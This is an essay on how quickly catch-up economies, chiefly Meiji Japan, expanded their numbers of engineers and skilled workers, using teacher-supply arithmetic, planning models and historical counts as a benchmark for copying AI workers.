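# The fastest buildups of skilled industrial workforces in catch-up economies, and how copying AI workers compares

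## How the growth of a skilled workforce is measured and what limits it

A catch-up economy is a country that industrializes after others and can adopt technology that already exists abroad, such as the steam engine or the blast furnace. Examples include Meiji Japan, the Soviet Union under its first five-year plans, South Korea and Taiwan. Each had to find people who could install, run, repair and eventually redesign this technology, and within a few decades each had many more such people than it started with.

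That record can now also serve as a point of comparison for artificial intelligence. A person takes years to become an engineer, whereas an AI developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it at the same time, each on a different task. If those copies do the work of skilled people, the supply of skilled work could grow much faster than any school system allows. To judge how much faster, one needs to know how fast any country has managed to increase its number of skilled people, and how much quality fell as a result. This is hard to establish, mostly because many of the high growth percentages describe enrolment or factory employment, or start from a very small number.

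### Three tiers of skill

The skilled industrial workforce here means the engineers, technicians and skilled manual workers who work in industry. Engineers design or direct technical work and usually have higher technical education. Technicians have mid-level technical schooling and work in roles between those of engineers and skilled manual workers. Skilled manual workers, such as fitters, toolmakers and electricians, have learned a trade through an apprenticeship, at a vocational school or on the job.

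Present-day professional bodies divide the field in much the same way. The International Engineering Alliance (2021) describes separate mutual recognition agreements for engineers, engineering technologists and engineering technicians. According to EIT, an engineering college, technicians usually study for two years, technologists for three or four, and engineers for at least four. The International Standard Classification of Occupations, as reproduced by WHO, also has a separate group for science and engineering professionals. Even though its members have accreditation boards to check their degrees, the Alliance claims only "substantial equivalence" between them. Nobody checked whether a Japanese engineer of 1900 and a Soviet engineer of 1932 had equivalent training, so each country's figures have to be given with that country's own definition.

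Each skill tier needs a separate count because the tiers differ in how long they take to train and when they run short. A country can have enough engineers but too few technicians and craftsmen to build much. In Britain in the 1960s, according to a paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, supply lagged behind demand for the higher skills and especially for the middle ones, those of technicians and craftsmen. The same paper treats retraining as a large part of the problem, since some crafts were disappearing while new ones lacked people.

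Growth in skill also differs from growth in industrial employment. Suppose an industry with a million workers, 100,000 of them skilled, hires another million people straight from farms. Industrial employment doubles, but the number of skilled workers stays the same and their share falls from 10% to 5%. This pattern is common because factories can divide complicated work into steps that a newcomer learns in weeks.

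### Stock, flow and doubling time

The stock of skilled workers is the number at work at a given date, and the flow is the number who enter or complete training in a given year. School statistics measure flows. Governments like to quote these figures because a flow can double in a year while the stock barely changes.

A hypothetical country has 100,000 engineers. Each year 2,000 graduate and 2,000 retire or die, so the stock stays constant. If new institutes double the flow of graduates to 4,000 a year, the stock grows by 2,000 people that year, or 2%. At 2% a year, the number of engineers would take 35 years to double.

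If the stock is S₁ at the start and S₂ after n years, the average annual growth rate is

g = (S₂ / S₁)^(1/n) − 1

and the doubling time, the time the stock would take to double at that rate, is

ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

Hungarian planners in the early 1960s wanted to raise the number of specialists with higher education, in all fields, from nearly 150,000 in 1960 to more than 330,000 in 1980, according to Timar's *Interrelation Between Manpower Needs and Planning the Development of the Educational System*, a paper for a 1962 UNESCO conference. That would multiply the total by 2.2 in twenty years, growing 4.0% a year and doubling in about eighteen years. They wanted the number of technicians to grow much faster, from about 55,000 to at least 250,000, or 7.9% a year with a doubling time of nine years. These were targets, not results, but they give a sense of how much growth a government that controlled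 its schools thought it could ask for.

### What the supply of teachers allows

Skilled people learn largely from other skilled people. This limits training capacity, the number of people a country can teach at once with the teachers, places and equipment it has. The simple formula below illustrates that limit.

Let a share f of the stock teach. Each teacher has r trainees, a share c of the trainees complete a course of T years, and nobody leaves the workforce. A stock of S people then contains fS teachers, who have rfS trainees, of whom cfrS graduate. After T years the stock has grown by the factor

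1 + cfr.

If 5% of 1,000 engineers teach and each teacher has 20 trainees, 50 teachers train 1,000 people. After five years of training, if no one drops out, there are 2,000 engineers. If 5% of the new engineers also teach, there are 4,000 after ten years. The number of engineers doubles every five years, a growth rate of 14.9% a year.

The assumption of no drop-outs is optimistic. According to Timar, 26 to 28% of entrants to Hungarian higher education dropped out between 1955 and 1960. If c is 0.7, the factor falls from 2 to 1.7 and growth falls to 11.2% a year. The table shows the effects of this and other changes, each applied to the same base case.

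| Case | Growth factor over one course | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: f = 5%, r = 20, c = 1, T = 5 | 2.0 | 14.9% | 5.0 |
| 30% drop out (c = 0.7) | 1.7 | 11.2% | 6.5 |
| A tenth of the old stock leaves during the course | 1.9 | 13.7% | 5.4 |
| 30% drop out and a tenth leaves | 1.6 | 9.9% | 7.4 |
| Larger classes (r = 30) | 2.5 | 20.1% | 3.8 |
| Twice as many teachers (f = 10%) | 3.0 | 24.6% | 3.2 |
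| Course half as long (T = 2.5) | 2.0 | 32.0% | 2.5 |

Halving the length of the course has the largest effect of any single change, because it exactly halves the doubling time. It is also the change most likely to alter what "engineer" means. A country that shortens its course from five years to two and a half may have removed only unnecessary material, or it may be giving engineering diplomas to people trained as technicians, and the formula gives the same doubling time in both cases.

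Larger classes have a similar weakness. Raising class size from 20 trainees to 30 increases growth to 20.1% a year if the same share of trainees finish. If crowding lowers the completion rate to two thirds, only 20 of the 30 finish and the gain disappears. If the school instead passes everyone, measured growth still rises, but the factories later receive less skilled workers.

Doubling the share of engineers who teach takes people away from production. In the example, it moves another 50 of the 950 practicing engineers into teaching, and after five years there are 3,000 engineers instead of 2,000. On these assumptions the change is well worthwhile, but the extra engineers come too late for a ministry that needs a steelworks finished next year. The best teachers are also often the best engineers.

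Teachers from abroad avoid this conflict. Suppose the country with 1,000 engineers hires 50 foreign teachers to work beside its own 50, and keeps them on without counting them in the stock. It has 3,000 engineers after five years instead of 2,000, 7,000 after ten years instead of 4,000, and 15,000 after fifteen years instead of 8,000. The stock grows 24.6% a year in the first five years, 18.5% in the next five and 16.5% in the last five, because the 50 foreigners make up a shrinking share of the teaching staff. In the long run the growth rate falls back towards 14.9%, but the stock stays nearly twice what it would have been, so the foreign teachers put the country about one doubling, or five years, ahead. The effect is much larger for a country with almost no teachers of its own, which can hardly start without foreigners.

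Retirements slow growth only slightly at first. Losing a tenth of the workforce over five years lowers annual growth from 14.9% to 13.7%, and a workforce that has just doubled is young, so few of its members retire for a couple of decades. War, emigration and political purges can slow growth more. So can promotion, because an engineer who becomes a ministry official no longer counts as part of the skilled workforce.

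### The planning model of Correa and Tinbergen

Economists worked seriously on this problem around 1960, when many newly independent countries were drawing up education plans. Héctor Correa and Jan Tinbergen published the best-known early model in 1962. Hayashi's *経済成長と教育投資* ("Economic Growth and Educational Investment"; 林, 1965) set out the model's equations and corrected some apparent misprints in its numbers.

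Correa and Tinbergen worked in the opposite direction from the formula above, starting with the economic growth a country wants and asking how many students it must have. Their model divides time into six-year periods, the length of both a secondary and a higher course. They assumed that each unit of output needs a fixed number of people with secondary education and a smaller fixed number with higher education, and that a tenth of the educated workforce dies or retires in each period. People who finish secondary school either take a job or continue to higher education, and those who finish higher education join the workforce.

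Teachers come out of the same stock that the schools are trying to build. If v is output, n₂ the number of secondary students and n₃ the number of students in higher education, the country needs this many people with higher education:

N₃ = 0.02v + 0.04n₂ + 0.08n₃.

The first term is the number of graduates who work in production. The other two are the numbers of graduates who teach, with one teacher for every 25 secondary students and one for every 12.5 students in higher education. Correa and Tinbergen took these coefficients from American experience.

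They then compared an economy that grows by 30% in six years (4.5% a year) with one that grows by 40% (5.8% a year). This small difference in growth makes a large difference to the number of students needed. With output at 100 in both cases, the faster economy needs 12.0 units of secondary students, compared with 9.4 in the slower one. It also needs 1.29 units of students in higher education, about a third more than the slower economy's 0.98. Their equations also imply that the share of graduates who teach rises from about 18% to about 22%.

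The simple formula gives the same result if one adds a term for losses. In the slower economy, 3.2% of graduates teach in higher education, with 12.5 students each, every student finishes, and a tenth of the stock of graduates leaves. The growth factor is 1 + 0.032 × 12.5 − 0.1, or 1.3, which matches the 30% growth assumed at the start. The simple formula leaves out the 15% of graduates who teach in secondary schools. Without them, no one would be prepared for university. A country that wants more engineers therefore has to employ many of its graduates as secondary school teachers, even though most of their pupils will never become engineers.

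Hayashi reports that Correa and Tinbergen worked out two ways for a country to move from the slower path to the faster one. One is to bring in educated foreigners, which puts the country on the faster path within one six-year period. The foreigners must supply 30% of that period's new workers with higher education and 24% of those with secondary education, and they must stay permanently.

A country that does not bring in foreign staff has to keep more of its young people in school, which leaves fewer at work. Its output grows by only 26% in the first six years, compared with 30% if it had changed nothing, and catches up with the faster path in the second six years. Even with this slower growth, the country has too few graduates in the first period, with 3.19 units against the 3.45 it needs. It can close the gap by cutting the number of teachers per secondary student by about a third, which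 raises class sizes from 25 to 38, or by using about a tenth fewer graduates per unit of output. Foreign staff and larger classes, the two measures that the simple formula suggested, therefore appear here too, even though growth accelerates by little more than one percentage point a year.

Thomas Balogh, an Oxford economist, wondered in print whether the model was a joke. According to Hayashi, his main objection was that no fixed relation exists between the number of educated people and the size of an economy. Advanced industries use semi-skilled workers even in complicated processes, and Western Nigeria had produced large numbers of school graduates who could not find work. Balogh thought expanding traditional education in Latin America would probably reduce output. He also pointed out that the model seems to require no teachers for primary schools and leaves out quality. He advised poor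 countries to hire and control foreign technicians themselves, and to send people abroad for special training.

Tinbergen conceded the point about quality. He was more optimistic about the fixed relation, and cited a cross-country comparison that showed a high correlation between economic variables and the number of people with a given education. Otherwise, he defended the model as a first step that others could elaborate. Hayashi found the reply inadequate and largely sided with Balogh.

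Sixty years after the exchange, I think Balogh was right about a good deal, but his strongest points concern what people do for an economy once they are educated.

The arithmetic of teachers and students holds whether or not graduates find useful work. But the Nigerian case does affect how to count them. A graduate without a job counts toward that year's flow of graduates but never joins the stock of skilled workers.

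A year later, Correa (1963), in *Productivity Changes and the Education of the Labour Force*, dropped the original model's assumption that output per worker never changes and let each level of education grow at its own rate. He showed that, in the long run, enrolment at every level tends to grow as fast as the fastest-growing group of workers. He estimated that if the labour force grows by 2.5% a year and output by 5%, enrolment would eventually grow by 4.9% a year in the United States and 6.3% in Guatemala. These estimates rest on data from ten countries and are shaky. For workers with six to twelve years of schooling, his key coefficient moved from −0.34 to 1.03 when he required the results to fit American proportions. Other planners kept building models despite such problems, and Emmerij, Blum and colleagues (1965), in *Econometric Models of Education, Some Applications*, presented models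 for Spain, Turkey and Greece.

### Limits other than teachers

No country puts half its engineers to work as teachers, even though under the simple formula its stock of engineers would then grow elevenfold in five years. This is partly because production would fall and partly because the schools would run out of people to teach.

Timar argued that the number of secondary school graduates limits the expansion of higher education, contrary to what he described as a widely held opinion that it needs only money and teachers. The Hungarian plan required higher education to admit nearly 40,000 students a year from 1975. More than 20% of each age group would have to complete higher education, compared with about 5% at the time. But at the schooling rates of 1958 to 1961, fewer than 40,000 pupils a year would have finished secondary school.

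The timetable therefore depends on earlier stages of schooling. Timar calculated that to have 34,000 graduates a year from 1976, Hungary needed enough pupils with secondary certificates by about 1971, and enough entering secondary school from 1966. He concluded that planners had to look 15 to 20 years ahead. A catch-up economy that already has many literate school-leavers can skip most of this wait, but one that lacks them will have trouble filling new engineering institutes.

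Timar also showed that in the three years before he wrote, nearly 50% more young people had met the requirements of the Hungarian entrance examinations than the universities could admit. A country with such a surplus can expand enrollment quickly for a few years by opening more places, but growth then slows to the rate at which secondary schools can supply qualified students.

Limits outside the schools include absorption, the economists' word for the ability of firms and public bodies to put newly available skilled labour to productive use. Absorption can lag well behind the schools' output. In his memoir *Development Cooperation as a Learning Process*, Tinbergen listed skilled workers, "from manual to managerial", among the bottlenecks that appear once a project is under way, along with material supplies and slow bureaucracies. But in many of the least developed countries, he recalled,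 the tightest limit was the number of projects that anyone had planned in enough detail to start. New engineers do little for a country with too few projects ready to start.

### Four checks on a growth rate

Any claim about how fast a country multiplied its skilled workforce has to pass four checks: the initial number of skilled workers, a constant definition of "skilled", quality and duration.

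A very small starting stock produces very high growth percentages, which is known as the small-base effect. Correa estimated from census figures that in 1950 Guatemala had 5,087 workers with more than twelve years of education and the United States had 8,310,199. Another 5,087 such workers would have doubled Guatemala's stock and raised the American one by 0.06%. Part of the effect is real, since a small country can borrow teachers for 5,000 students but no one can lend teachers for eight million. Still, the growth rate from a country's first decade of industry is a poor guide to how fast its skilled workforce could grow later, and the absolute number of people added should always appear next to the percentage.

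Definitions of skilled workers change over time, often for good reasons. Hungary's education reform, for example, was to move the training of technicians from secondary schools to higher education. On the planned figures, a count of people with higher education that excludes technicians in 1960 but includes them in 1980 rises from 150,000 to 580,000, or 7.0% a year. A count that includes them in both years rises from 205,000 to 580,000, or 5.3% a year. Definitions also differ between countries. Correa tried to sort his workers by years of schooling, but he could not do it properly for Guatemala, where secondary school lasted only four years, so even the figure of 5,087 is too high.

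Quality is the hardest of the four to check, because a diploma looks the same whatever its holder knows. The best evidence is usually indirect: course lengths, entry requirements, student failure rates, and accident and scrap rates in factories. Timar calculated that even if 90 to 98% of pupils with good marks or better went on to secondary school, the Hungarian plan would still need 37% of those with the lowest passing mark, fewer than 1% of whom had gone on in 1960. He warned against lowering marking standards to meet the target and wanted better teaching in the lower schools instead. Better teaching takes longer, so a country in a hurry has an incentive to lower the standards.

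A fair growth rate for a skilled workforce covers at least one full course of training, and preferably several, so that people taught by the new teachers have had time to join the workforce. Short bursts of growth draw on sources that soon run out, such as a backlog of qualified applicants, a single intake of foreign teachers, or skilled people recruited from other work. Slower growth can also add more in total if it lasts. Growth of 15% a year for three years multiplies a workforce by 1.5, while growth of 7% a year for twenty years multiplies it by 3.9.

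## Foreign advisors and home-trained engineers in Meiji Japan

In 1868 a coalition of samurai, acting in the name of the young emperor Meiji, overthrew the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled Japan for more than 250 years. The new leaders wanted Western-style railways, telegraphs, mines and shipyards. Hardly anyone in Japan could build these, so there were few people to teach others how.

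Meiji Japan began by importing expertise. The government hired foreigners, sent students abroad and paid for translations of technical books, and some of the foreigners taught the Japanese who would replace them. Japan had almost no such teachers of its own, so its experience is a good example of what a few imported teachers can do. The figures on its engineers are also unusually good, because most of the later ones came from a small number of schools that published lists of their graduates.

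### The hired foreigners

The Japanese called their foreign employees *oyatoi gaikokujin*, "hired foreigners". Shoji Uemura, in *近代日本における工学士勤務先の産業分類* ("Industrial Classification of the Workplaces of Engineering Graduates in Modern Japan"), writes that their number peaked in 1874 at more than 900. Many were skilled workmen rather than engineers. Yoshida, in *Educational systems for the training of scientists and engineers in Meiji Japan*, counts 527 foreigners in state service in 1875, of whom 205 were engineers. Subtracting 527 from 900 suggests that perhaps 400 foreigners worked for private employers, though the two totals come from different years and possibly from different kinds of record.

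The British dominated the foreign staff of the Ministry of Public Works, which ran the government's industrial projects. The ministry's railway, mining and lighthouse departments employed more than four fifths of that staff. Germans were the largest group of foreigners in the Ministry of Education, and most of the army's foreigners were French. By the 1880s the state employed more foreign teachers than foreign engineers, but in private firms foreign engineers outnumbered foreign teachers until the 1890s.

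Foreign advisors and teachers were expensive. The Ministry of Education paid its American advisor, David Murray, 600 yen a month in 1874. Three years later, the president of the new University of Tokyo earned only 400. Of the 123 foreign teachers whose salaries Yoshida found, 80 earned more than 300 yen a month. A Japanese engineer just out of college started at 30 yen or less in government service, so one such teacher cost as much as ten new engineers. Foreign salaries took up about 14% of the Ministry of Education's budget in 1874 and about a third of the University of Tokyo's in its first year, 1877–78. But the government does not seem to have overpaid by international standards. *Foreign Engineers Employed by Meiji Japanese Government* (2020), a researcher's website, compares these salaries with public works pay in British India, where an ordinary engineer earned the equivalent of 300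 to 500 yen a month and a senior one more than 1,000. The British struggled to fill their posts even at those rates.

Between 1875 and 1878, the number of foreigners in state service fell from 527 to 321, and the number of engineers among them fell by 42%, from 205 to 118. Yoshida attributes this to the foreigners' cost and to the experience that Japanese engineers had gained. Home-trained graduates can have had very little to do with it, because the government's engineering college produced its first graduates only in 1879, and the University of Tokyo had produced just three civil engineers by the end of 1878. Most of the first replacements must have learned beside the foreigners or studied abroad. The government may also have left some posts empty, since the Ministry of Public Works suffered budget cuts in these years.

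More than 500 students went abroad between 1868 and 1874, most often to the United States, followed by Britain, Germany and France. By 1873 student grants took up about 18% of the Ministry of Education's budget, a larger share than its foreign staff took up in 1874. Some students did not study much, and others changed subjects whenever they liked, so the government abolished the grants in 1873 and offered loans instead. Engineering remained the most popular field for overseas students throughout the Meiji period, which ended in 1912. Of the returning engineers whose careers Yoshida could trace, almost a quarter joined the navy and 15% worked on railways.

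### The Imperial College of Engineering

The most productive use of foreign staff was probably the Imperial College of Engineering in Tokyo, which the Ministry of Public Works established in 1871 and opened in 1873, explicitly to replace costly foreigners. *Engineering Education and the Spirit of Samurai*, a thesis on the college, notes that its founders, Yozo Yamao and Hirobumi Ito, had both studied in Britain. Opponents objected that Japan had no industry for the graduates to work in. According to a story one graduate told in 1891, Yamao answered that if the college produced the people, they would find the industry.

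Ito recruited the staff in Britain. William Rankine, a professor of engineering in Glasgow, recommended the first principal, 24-year-old Henry Dyer. Dyer arrived in June 1873, and eight other foreign professors soon joined him. The college opened in August with 32 students.

Dyer's course lasted six years, in three stages of two years each. Students first took introductory courses, then specialized in one of seven fields: civil engineering, mechanical engineering, telegraphy, architecture, practical chemistry, mining or metallurgy. The college added shipbuilding in 1882. For the last two years, students worked full time on the ministry's mines, railways, lighthouses and telegraph lines, supervised by its departments. Dyer combined the British habit of learning engineering on the job with a more academic curriculum that drew on the polytechnic in Zurich. The University of Tokyo, which also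 taught engineering, gave its students three years of courses and left practical work to the summer vacations. By 1886, the university had produced 58 engineers and the college 211.

The 211 graduates were fewer than half of those who started. Wada, in *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation*, counts 493 students admitted by 1886. Another 100 finished at the Imperial University, which absorbed the college that year, so 63% of entrants eventually graduated and 182 did not. The share who failed to graduate was higher than in Hungarian higher education in the 1950s. The course was hard to finish because it covered a foreign country's engineering, lasted six years and had an almost entirely British staff.

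Still, the college began to supply its own teachers within three years of its first graduation. It sent 11 of the 23 graduates of 1879 to Britain for further study, appointed ten graduates to its teaching staff in 1882 and added eight more, as assistant professors, in 1883. *If We Build It, We Will Come* (Hiraiwa, Braguinsky and Agarwal, 2026) found that home-trained graduates made up almost half of the engineering faculty by the merger of 1886 and more than 90% from the 1910s. A few foreigners stayed much longer than the rest. Edward Divers, a chemist who succeeded Dyer as principal, taught in Tokyo for 26 years.

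The number of graduates rose much more slowly than the number of Japanese teachers. According to Hiraiwa and colleagues, 20 to 30 engineers usually graduated each year at first, and the number began to grow steadily only in the mid-1890s, reaching almost 200 a year in the 1910s. So the foreigners mainly helped by making a domestic teaching staff possible. Nine of them were enough to open the college, while the state employed some 200 foreign engineers in other work.

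The college also needed students who could follow its lectures. In 1873 Japan had only 20 modern middle schools, and about 40% of boys attended elementary school. But it had an advantage that many later developers lacked, because the samurai had been an educated class for generations and had just lost their old occupation. Former samurai families made up about a fifteenth of the population, but according to a history that Wada cites, they supplied more than 80% of the Imperial University's science and engineering students in 1890. Ten of the 11 graduates whom the college sent to Britain also came from this class. Japan could therefore fill its first engineering courses without waiting for the new schools to produce graduates, though it could not have filled very large courses this way.

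### Putting the knowledge into Japanese

Foreign teachers taught in foreign languages, which slowed training. At the Kaisei Gakko, one of the schools that became the University of Tokyo, first-year students studied only languages, and the government opened seven special schools to prepare applicants for it. Five closed in 1877 for lack of money.

Translation removed part of this burden, and it reached people who would never attend a college. For *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and not many more were in Japanese. By 1890, Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French.

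At first publishers could not translate Western manuals, because Japanese had no words for much of what they described. No publisher had much reason to invent a vocabulary that its competitors could use. The government instead produced a large dictionary with Japanese technical terms and subsidized many translations. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the translators whose employers they could identify worked for the government.

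They then tested whether this affected industry. For each industry, they compared the wording of English technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The more similar the wording, the more the industry had to gain from British inventions, so textiles had a lot to gain and charcoal making had little. Between 1880 and 1910, a Japanese industry that was one standard deviation higher on this measure had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared only after the burst of translation in the 1880s. It also appeared, more weakly, in countries that used one of the four main technical languages, but on average it did not appear in other poor countries.

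This is decent evidence that access to technical knowledge helped, and the timing fits well. How much of the effect came from books is less clear. The first home-trained engineers started work in the same decade, and they too would have been most useful in industries that relied on British technology. But textile firms employed few graduate engineers for their size, at most about two per thousand workers, so most of the people who ran the mills must have learned outside a degree course. Juhász and colleagues claim only that codified knowledge may have been necessary for industrialization, and that it was not sufficient.

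### The higher technical schools

The college and the universities trained an elite. In 1881 the government opened a school in Tokyo to train lower-grade engineers. It became the Tokyo Higher Technical School after an education reform in 1900. Similar schools opened in Osaka, Kyoto, Nagoya, Kumamoto, Sendai, Yonezawa, Akita and Kiryu. English-language studies often call these schools technical colleges.

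*Invention by College Graduates in Science and Engineering during Japan's Industrialization* (Yamaguchi, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose of these schools as training mid-level engineers to apply technical knowledge on the factory floor and manage the workers there. The schools also trained teachers for lower-level schools. To avoid competing with the universities, they at first concentrated on applied subjects such as dyeing, weaving, ceramics, brewing and marine engines, most of which were trades Japan already had. A graduate might set up his own workshop or advise local weavers and potters as a prefectural instructor, so Western methods reached small firms that would never have hired an engineer.

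In 1900 university graduates still outnumbered graduates of the higher technical schools among working engineers. By 1920 the technical schools had supplied 9,137 working engineers, almost twice the universities' 5,025. The ratio was more than two to one in mechanical engineering and chemistry, but much closer to even in civil engineering, mining and electrical engineering.

### How many engineers were at work

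These figures come from the historian Hoshimi Uchida. In *技術者の増加・分布と日本の工業化* ("The Increase and Distribution of Engineers and Japan's Industrialization", 1988), he used official lists, alumni directories and school registers to count the engineers working in Japan at ten-year intervals.

| Year | Pioneers | University graduates | Higher technical school graduates | All engineers | Added in the decade | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
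|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 61 | 25 | – | 86 | – | – | – |
| 1890 | 89 | 314 | 79 | 482 | 396 | 18.8% | 4.0 |
| 1900 | 54 | 859 | 652 | 1,565 | 1,083 | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| 1910 | 34 | 1,921 | 3,123 | 5,078 | 3,513 | 12.5% | 5.9 |
| 1920 | – | 5,025 | 9,137 | 14,162 | 9,084 | 10.8% | 6.8 |

The "pioneers" became engineers before the schools had any graduates. Some were scholars of Western learning who changed careers, some had trained under foreigners at the Nagasaki and Yokosuka yards or on the Osaka railway, and others had studied abroad.

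The English abstract of Uchida (1988), *Distribution of Engineers and Their Roles in the Changing Business, 1920*, gives the 1920 total as 1,400, a misprint for 14,000. The same sentence puts the total at 2.8 times that of ten years earlier, and 2.8 times the 1910 figure of 5,078 is about 14,200.

The number of engineers grew fastest in the 1880s, at 18.8% a year, but that decade also added the fewest, about 40 a year. In the 1910s the number grew by only 10.8% a year, but that added more than 900 engineers annually. Had the 1880s rate continued, Japan would have had about 85,000 engineers in 1920, six times the actual number. The growth rate from 1890 to 1920, 11.9% a year, is a much better guide to what the schools could sustain. At that rate, the number of engineers doubled about every six years.

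Uchida's starting figure of 86 engineers in 1880 excludes foreigners. Yoshida puts the number of foreign engineers that year at about half its 1874 peak, so roughly 100 still worked for the Japanese state. Including them brings the 1880 total to nearly 190 and lowers growth over the following decade from 18.8% to roughly 10% a year, or slightly more if any foreigners remained in 1890. Much of the growth in the 1880s therefore came from Japanese engineers replacing foreign ones. This saved money and mattered a great deal to the government, but the amount of engineering work grew more slowly than the number of Japanese engineers.

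Uchida also left out most people who had learned engineering at work. The Engineering Society's membership list for 1892 contained 1,395 engineers, nearly three times his total for 1890. Uemura found that 67% of them had learned on the job, mostly at government works under foreigners or under Japanese who had studied abroad. Only 25% had degrees, and on the railways only 13% did.

The right list depends on what one wants to count. Some of the society's members would probably count as technicians or senior foremen today, but they ran much of the railway system. Growth from the 1,395 members on the society's list in 1892 to Uchida's 14,162 graduates in 1920 comes to 8.6% a year. This is too low, since the final figure leaves out anyone who had learned on the job. But it suggests that part of Uchida's 11.9% reflects graduates replacing engineers without diplomas.

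The definition of an engineer also matters at the upper end. Uchida counted graduates of higher technical schools as full engineers, and their number grew by 17.2% a year from 1890 to 1920, while the number of university graduates grew by 9.7% a year. The lower figure is the better measure if the technical schools' graduates were closer to technicians. Uchida also excluded architects unless they worked for private firms or in the industrial departments of government.

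His breakdown by employer shows that 53 of Japan's 482 engineers worked in its schools in 1890, and 169 of 1,565 in 1900. That is 11% in both years, about twice the share in the base case of the earlier formula. By 1920 the share had fallen to 4%, as industry hired far more people and the schools grew more slowly.

The universities kept many of their best graduates, even though industry came to pay much better. Hiraiwa and colleagues credit the professors, who won more control over their universities and set up research institutes. Using a model of career choice, they estimate that the universities would otherwise have lost more than 40% of their top faculty by the 1930s.

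### Compared with richer countries

Uchida also found that between 1880 and 1920 the number of engineers grew slightly faster in Japan than in the United States, and much faster than in Britain, France or Germany. Yet in 1920 Japan had only as many engineers as France had in 1900, the United States in 1890, Britain in 1880 and Germany in 1870. Japan was even further behind France in engineers per person, because it had a larger population.

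Growth rates depend heavily on the starting point. France had about 14,000 school-trained engineers in 1900 and 18,000 in 1920, growth of 1.3% a year. Over the same period Japan went from 1,565 to 14,162, or 11.6% a year. Uchida gives US census figures of 38,000 engineers in 1900 and 134,000 in 1920, or 6.5% a year. That is little more than half the Japanese rate, but the United States added 96,000 engineers while Japan added fewer than 13,000.

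Uchida acknowledged that these data were weak. None of the five countries had official statistics on engineers for the whole period. The American census let people describe their own occupation, so its count of engineers included skilled workers and assistants. For Britain he had only the membership of engineering societies, which missed everyone who had not joined. Membership lists can also overstate growth. Membership of the Association of German Engineers rose from 367 in 1860 to 3,959 in 1880, or 12.6% a year, which looks as fast as anything in Japan, but the association was only four years old in 1860 and much of its growth came from existing engineers joining. Uchida's ranking is probably right in broad terms, since the gap between Japan and Europe is so large. The exact length of Japan's lag is much less certain, and so is its narrow lead over the United States.

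### Finding work for the graduates

For about 15 years the schools trained engineers faster than industry could employ them. In 1880 all 86 engineers worked for the government, because no private firm used much Western technology. Wada found, mostly from their memoirs, that many early graduates of the Imperial College of Engineering struggled to find jobs. He also followed the 25 chemistry students who graduated from 1879 to 1885. Only two started in private industry, and 22 became officials or teachers.

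Students on government scholarships owed the state seven years of service, so in principle they had guaranteed jobs. But the Ministry of Public Works anticipated a shortage of work as early as 1875, when it introduced a kind of on-leave status for technical staff it had no work for. In 1882 it released its scholarship students from service because it could no longer promise to employ them. Hikomatsu Iwasaki, a mechanical engineer, graduated the following year and could not find a job until a personal contact got him into the navy. Chokuro Kadono trained as a railway engineer on a scholarship that bound him to seven years' service, yet in 1891 the government had no place for him. He went to the United States, and on his return in 1896 he had several offers, which he attributed to an improvement in society rather than any change in himself.

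Money was one reason for these troubles. Private firms could not easily pay an engineer's salary, and the Onoda cement works had no engineer in 1883. When a government minister suggested inviting an official engineer to inspect the plant, the manager hesitated because of the expense. The ministry sent one anyway, and he found nothing wrong. Pay rose quickly once business improved. During the company boom of 1886 to 1889, one railway engineer left a government job paying 35 yen a month for a private one paying 120.

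Status was another reason graduates preferred government work. Many came from samurai families, for whom public office was honourable and private business was not. In 1884 an engineer agreed to join a Tokyo gasworks, then refused when he learned that it would become a private company.

The factories were not ready for graduates either. In many of them, a foreman hired his own team, trained it and divided up the work, which left young engineers with little to do. Gonpei Kuwada, who worked at the Kawasaki shipyard from 1903 to 1910, remembered that craftsmen would not start a job on a manager's order without their foreman's permission. The graduates' training was also partly at fault. Around 1910, a Tokyo professor complained that the university taught too much design and too little about how to run a factory.

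Memoirs are imperfect evidence of how common all this was. Most of the writers had done well, and successful people like to exaggerate their early hardships. But those who failed seldom wrote anything, so conditions may also have been worse than the memoirs suggest. The employment figures support the general picture. Private employers had 38% of the engineers in Uchida's data in 1890, 53% in 1900 and 73% in 1920. Wada concludes that students did not commonly go straight from university into private firms before 1900.

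Japan trained engineers before its industry was large enough to employ them all, so the government employed engineers on railways, harbours and telegraphs. Many moved to private firms once these could pay them. Yamao's prediction came true, but it took about 20 years. Chemists waited the longest because the chemical industry developed late. Until 1910, many chemistry graduates of the higher technical schools taught, inspected goods at customs or examined patents.

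Uchida argued that firms employed engineers largely to prepare for future growth, not just to keep existing plants running. Output per engineer fell in four of the six industries he examined, when it should have stayed level or risen if engineers had been needed only for current production. The industries with the most engineers per worker also grew the fastest, led by electric power. However, the comparison covers only six industries and relies on employment data of uneven quality. A new industry such as electric power would also have needed many engineers and grown quickly from its small base in any case.

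### Patents and the quality of graduates

Patents are a rough measure of how good the engineers were. Yamaguchi and colleagues matched all Japanese patents from 1885 to 1940 with the science and engineering graduates of the imperial universities and higher technical schools up to 1920. In 1900, university graduates received 1.1% of domestic patents and technical school graduates 1.3%. By 1920 these shares had risen to 9.4% and 7.3%, and the total number of domestic patents had tripled. People with neither qualification still received five out of six domestic patents that year.

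About 19% of university engineers and 13% of technical school graduates obtained at least one patent. Among inventors with patents granted by 1920, university graduates averaged 2.6 patents, technical school graduates 2.1 and others 1.6. University graduates were the most likely to have a patent listed in a directory of important inventions, though under 3% did.

The most useful comparison, between early and late classes, suggests that rapid expansion did not badly lower standards. The Tokyo technical school had 157 graduates before 1890, of whom 17.8% became inventors, and 2,516 from 1911 to 1920, of whom 16.3% became inventors. Among university graduates, the share rose from 15.4% in the classes before 1890 to 20.9% in those of the 1890s and then held steady. However, later graduates worked in an economy with more firms that wanted patents, which could hide some decline in their training.

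Across all higher technical schools, however, the share of graduates who obtained a patent fell from 17.8% in the earliest classes to 10.8% in those of 1911 to 1920. Most of this decline came from the newer schools, whose graduates were generally less likely to patent. Weaker teaching could explain this, but so could location, since graduates patented more in regions with more industry and tended to patent near where they had studied. Akita's school, for instance, specialized in mining, which had few inventors compared with chemistry or electrical engineering.

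## Compressed training of Soviet engineers, 1928 to 1941

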